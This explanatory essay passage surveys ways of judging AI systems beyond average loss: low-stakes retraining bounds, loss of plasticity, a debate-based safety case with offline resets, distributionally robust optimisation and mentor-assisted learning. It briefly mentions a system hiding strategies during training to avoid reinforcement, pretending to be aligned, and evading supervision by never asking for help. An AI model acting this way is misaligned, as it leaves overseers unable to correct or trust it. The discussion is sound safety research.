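Nearly every standard so far uses an average to evaluate a system, so many good decisions can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for film recommendations but not for flying planes, because a crash can't be offset by any number of smooth landings.

### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a *low-stakes* setting, in which no small group of decisions matters much. A developer can then keep training the system on the cases that arise. When the cases change, the system may do badly for a while, but further training corrects it before it does much damage.

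Christiano expresses this as a bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of a well-behaved one by at most an amount of order

ρk√T.

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions worth 1 each, and ρk is 1. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is about 100, or 1 per cent of the total. Over a million decisions it would be about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

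The bound stops being useful if the developer reacts slowly. With ρ = 1 and a delay of 100 decisions, the bound reaches 10,000, which is the most that can be lost. The bound also guarantees nothing if a single decision can lose everything, because ρ is then 10,000 and the bound is at least a million.

As in the argument for imitation, we can switch decisions one at a time, here from a well-behaved system to the real one. The total shortfall is the sum of what each switch adds when all later decisions are good. The developer therefore only has to keep these amounts small on the decisions the system actually faces. For convex losses, no-regret learning limits the sum to order √T.

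Christiano acknowledges that neural networks don't have convex losses, but he expects something similar to hold for them as long as training can find a well-behaved system about as easily as a badly behaved one. Nobody can calculate the exact value of each decision either, because some consequences take years to appear.

Low stakes also don't rule out disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people didn't understand the steps, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody recognises.

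### Can a network keep learning?

Continued training works only if the network stays able to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell apart two new kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88 per cent of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse. In another experiment, a simulated walking robot eventually failed on every attempt, although its environment never changed.

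This *loss of plasticity* would make each new shift harder to adapt to than the last. Dohare and colleagues prevented it by resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each step. Developers also commonly train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, but this is expensive.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same problem in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the delay. Leading models are far larger, so the experiments don't show whether the problem would appear in them within a realistic amount of training.

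### Making a deployment low-stakes

Developers can lower the stakes by restricting what a system can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. The assistant works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the data centre. Training continues throughout, with AI systems debating whether the assistant's answers and actions are right.

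The argument requires a limit on the share of wrong actions, and a deployment in which that many wrong actions can't cause unacceptable harm. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions between resets and at most 1 per cent are wrong. Then at most 10 actions are wrong, which is tolerable if serious harm would take 50 coordinated errors, but not if it would take one.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. Among other gaps, developers can't reliably rule out that a system is avoiding some strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. The argument also fails where a few errors can cause great harm, because continued training would come too late to prevent it. A developer would then need assurance in advance that the system wasn't just pretending to be aligned.

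### Why a large penalty is not enough

One response is to keep the average but assign a very large loss to irreversible mistakes. This makes sense in principle, but the average becomes almost impossible to measure. With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 0.0136 to 13,600 when the largest possible loss rises from 1 to a million.

Suppose a mistake with a loss of a million occurs once in ten million decisions. It adds 0.1 to the average loss, as much as a mistake with a loss of 1 that occurs once in ten decisions. But a test of 10,000 cases has a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Forecasts of rare failures can help, though they rely on test cases that resemble those in deployment.

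### The worst distribution in a set

Another approach is to judge a system by its worst average over several distributions. *Distributionally robust optimisation* looks for the model θ with the lowest value of

max over Q in 𝒬 of the average loss of θ on cases drawn from Q,

where 𝒬 is a set of distributions that the developer wants to be prepared for. The developer no longer has to choose a single reference distribution but does have to choose the set, and that choice can also reverse a ranking.

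In the earlier two-model example, Model 2's error rate is 8 per cent whatever the mixture of common and rare cases. If the set contains every such mixture, Model 1's worst average is 30 per cent, so Model 2 is better. If rare cases never make up more than a fifth of cases, Model 1's worst average is 7.6 per cent, so Model 1 is better.

Making the set very broad can defeat its purpose. Suppose it contains every distribution in which no individual case is more than five times as common as in training. For each model, the worst of these distributions puts as much weight as possible on the cases that model gets wrong, which multiplies its training error by five. Model 1's error rises from 4.8 to 24 per cent and Model 2's from 8 to 40 per cent, so their ranking is the same as on the training distribution.

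*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves a general version of this result for sets defined by certain measures of distance from the training distribution. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 100 per cent, the classifiers that minimise it are the same ones that minimise the ordinary error rate.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a narrower set. They divide the training cases into groups according to features that might mislead a model, and the set contains every mixture of those groups. The worst average across the set is the average for the worst group. One of their tasks was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

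| Task | Ordinary training, average accuracy | Ordinary training, worst group | Group method, average accuracy | Group method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Whether two sentences agree or conflict | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Accuracy in the worst group rose by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early to get these gains. Networks trained for longer with the usual settings fitted almost every training case, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. The group method then made little or no difference to the worst group's test accuracy on two of the three tasks.

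The method also requires someone to know which features might mislead the model, as broader training data does, though some newer versions form the groups automatically. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how often a language model currently solved them, and gave more weight to groups with a high loss. On mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems that models solved at least once in eight attempts by 9 to 13 per cent, relative to standard training. Here the worst-case objective improved average performance, probably because much of ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve.

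*Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. Weighting the prompts in an existing pool improved worst-case quality across groups and hardly changed average quality.

### When the set moves with the model

A fixed set has the same weakness as a fixed distribution if deploying a model changes the cases. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) therefore use the set of all distributions within a certain distance of D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, so the set changes when the developer deploys a new model.

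Retraining against the worst distribution in each new set provably converges to a robust version of a performatively stable model if ωεβ/γ is below 1. This is the condition from the 2020 theorem on retraining with an extra factor, ω, and with β and γ now describing the worst-case loss. The factor ω limits how far the worst distribution can move compared with how far D(θ) moves.

One test of robust retraining used simulated people who changed their features in response to the model, with a majority group making up 80 per cent of the population. In one condition, ordinary retraining produced a classifier that was correct for 90 per cent of the majority and 54 per cent of the minority. With robust retraining, the figures were 71 and 66 per cent. Per 1,000 people, that is about 149 more errors in the majority and 24 fewer in the minority.

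Protecting the worst group reduced average performance much more in the experiment by Peet-Pare and colleagues than in those by Sagawa and colleagues. Peet-Pare and colleagues used a linear classifier and designed the data so that it couldn't fit both groups at once. The size of the reduction depends heavily on whether one model can perform well on every group.

Developers may also be unsure how people will respond to a model. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) uses a set of possible distribution maps around the developer's best guess, and reports that doing so can keep the true performative risk low even when the guess is far off.

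In the biased coin example, suppose the forecaster knows only that ε, the forecast's influence on the coin, is between 0.1 and 0.3. For any slope except zero, the performative risk is highest when ε is 0.1. The best slope for that worst case is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, compared with 1/3 if the forecaster knew that ε was 0.2. Uncertainty about the forecast's influence therefore leads to a less extreme forecast. If ε turns out to be 0.2, the smaller slope adds only 0.004 to the loss.

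All these methods still average the loss within each distribution, so the worst-served group of patients can have a low average loss even if one in a thousand dies from an avoidable error.

### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the average with the chance of getting through the whole deployment without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. They calculate this chance by multiplying the chances of avoiding a catastrophe at each step.

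This is a much stricter standard. In the low-stakes example, losing 1 per cent of the value of 10,000 decisions was tolerable. But a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps makes a catastrophe practically certain. To keep the overall chance at 1 per cent, the chance per step has to be about one in a million.

An agent can't learn to meet this standard by trial and error, because its first error may be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a *mentor* for help, and the mentor shows it what to do in the current situation. They want the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

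This is provably impossible in general. For any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, there are environments where it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. In these environments, the possible inputs fall into many small sections, and the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in another, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but a long deployment contains enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

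The task becomes possible under further assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. An action that the mentor chose in one situation must also be almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. The agent then works as follows:

1. Use an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do.
2. Look for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the predicted action.
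3. If there is one, take the action. Otherwise, ask the mentor.
4. Ask at random now and then as well, to improve the predictions.

The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the third step limits how dangerous each one can be. If the agent makes 100 mistakes and each adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe, together they add at most 0.1 per cent. As deployments get longer, the agent uses a stricter test of similarity, and the total added risk approaches zero.

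*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn rewards. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, where each faces the situations its own actions lead to. Some earlier work compares the two only in situations the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent that has trapped itself in a hopeless state counts as successful, because nobody could do better from there. The choice of situations can therefore determine whether an irreversible mistake affects the score at all.

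The agent's shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the deployment, but sometimes only slightly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(2n + 2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the bound falls to 1 per cent after 100 million steps, but with ten it takes 10^44.

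The agent also needs a perfect measure of similarity between situations. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests in CoinRun where researchers moved the coin and the agent could then hand control to a mentor. The two best rules were to ask whenever the agent gave even its preferred action a low probability, and to ask at random with a fixed chance at each step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random. Asking at random worked only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm, so the mentor still had time to take over.

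Plaut reports that 12 language models attempted 144 simulated tasks with software tools, with and without an instruction to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. The instruction raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may have come from the general warning rather than the option to quit.

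A misaligned system could avoid supervision by not asking for help. Plaut accepts this and intends the method as part of training a system to be aligned, rather than as a way to detect misalignment.

### Acting without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent knows how unfamiliar each input is and starts with a policy that works well on familiar ones. Rewards change only gradually between similar inputs, so the agent can safely explore slightly unfamiliar inputs. It always abstains on very unfamiliar ones.

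If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero. If every input is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee this, and the agent should always abstain. The approach also works only if the agent can safely do nothing, which may not be possible for a car in fast traffic.

### Which decisions need more than an average

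An average is enough when the losses that can build up before anyone corrects the system are small compared with what is at stake. Whether they are small depends on how people use the system as well as on how good it is. An average is enough for a coding assistant if someone reviews its changes and can reverse them, but not if the assistant can delete the only copy of a database.

The number of decisions a system makes before it is corrected includes those made by every copy. If a million copies share a flaw, individually harmless mistakes can add up to serious damage within a day.

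Whether an average is enough also depends on who bears the loss. A single loan can be low-stakes for a bank with thousands of borrowers, because one default is a small part of its average, but that default may ruin the borrower.

Many uses involve some decisions where a mistake can be undone and some where it cannot. If a developer can recognise the irreversible ones beforehand, the system can ask for approval on those and learn from its mistakes on the rest, where an average is a reasonable standard. If nobody can recognise them beforehand, asking for approval doesn't solve the problem, and retraining comes too late. The remaining protection is to limit what the system can do.
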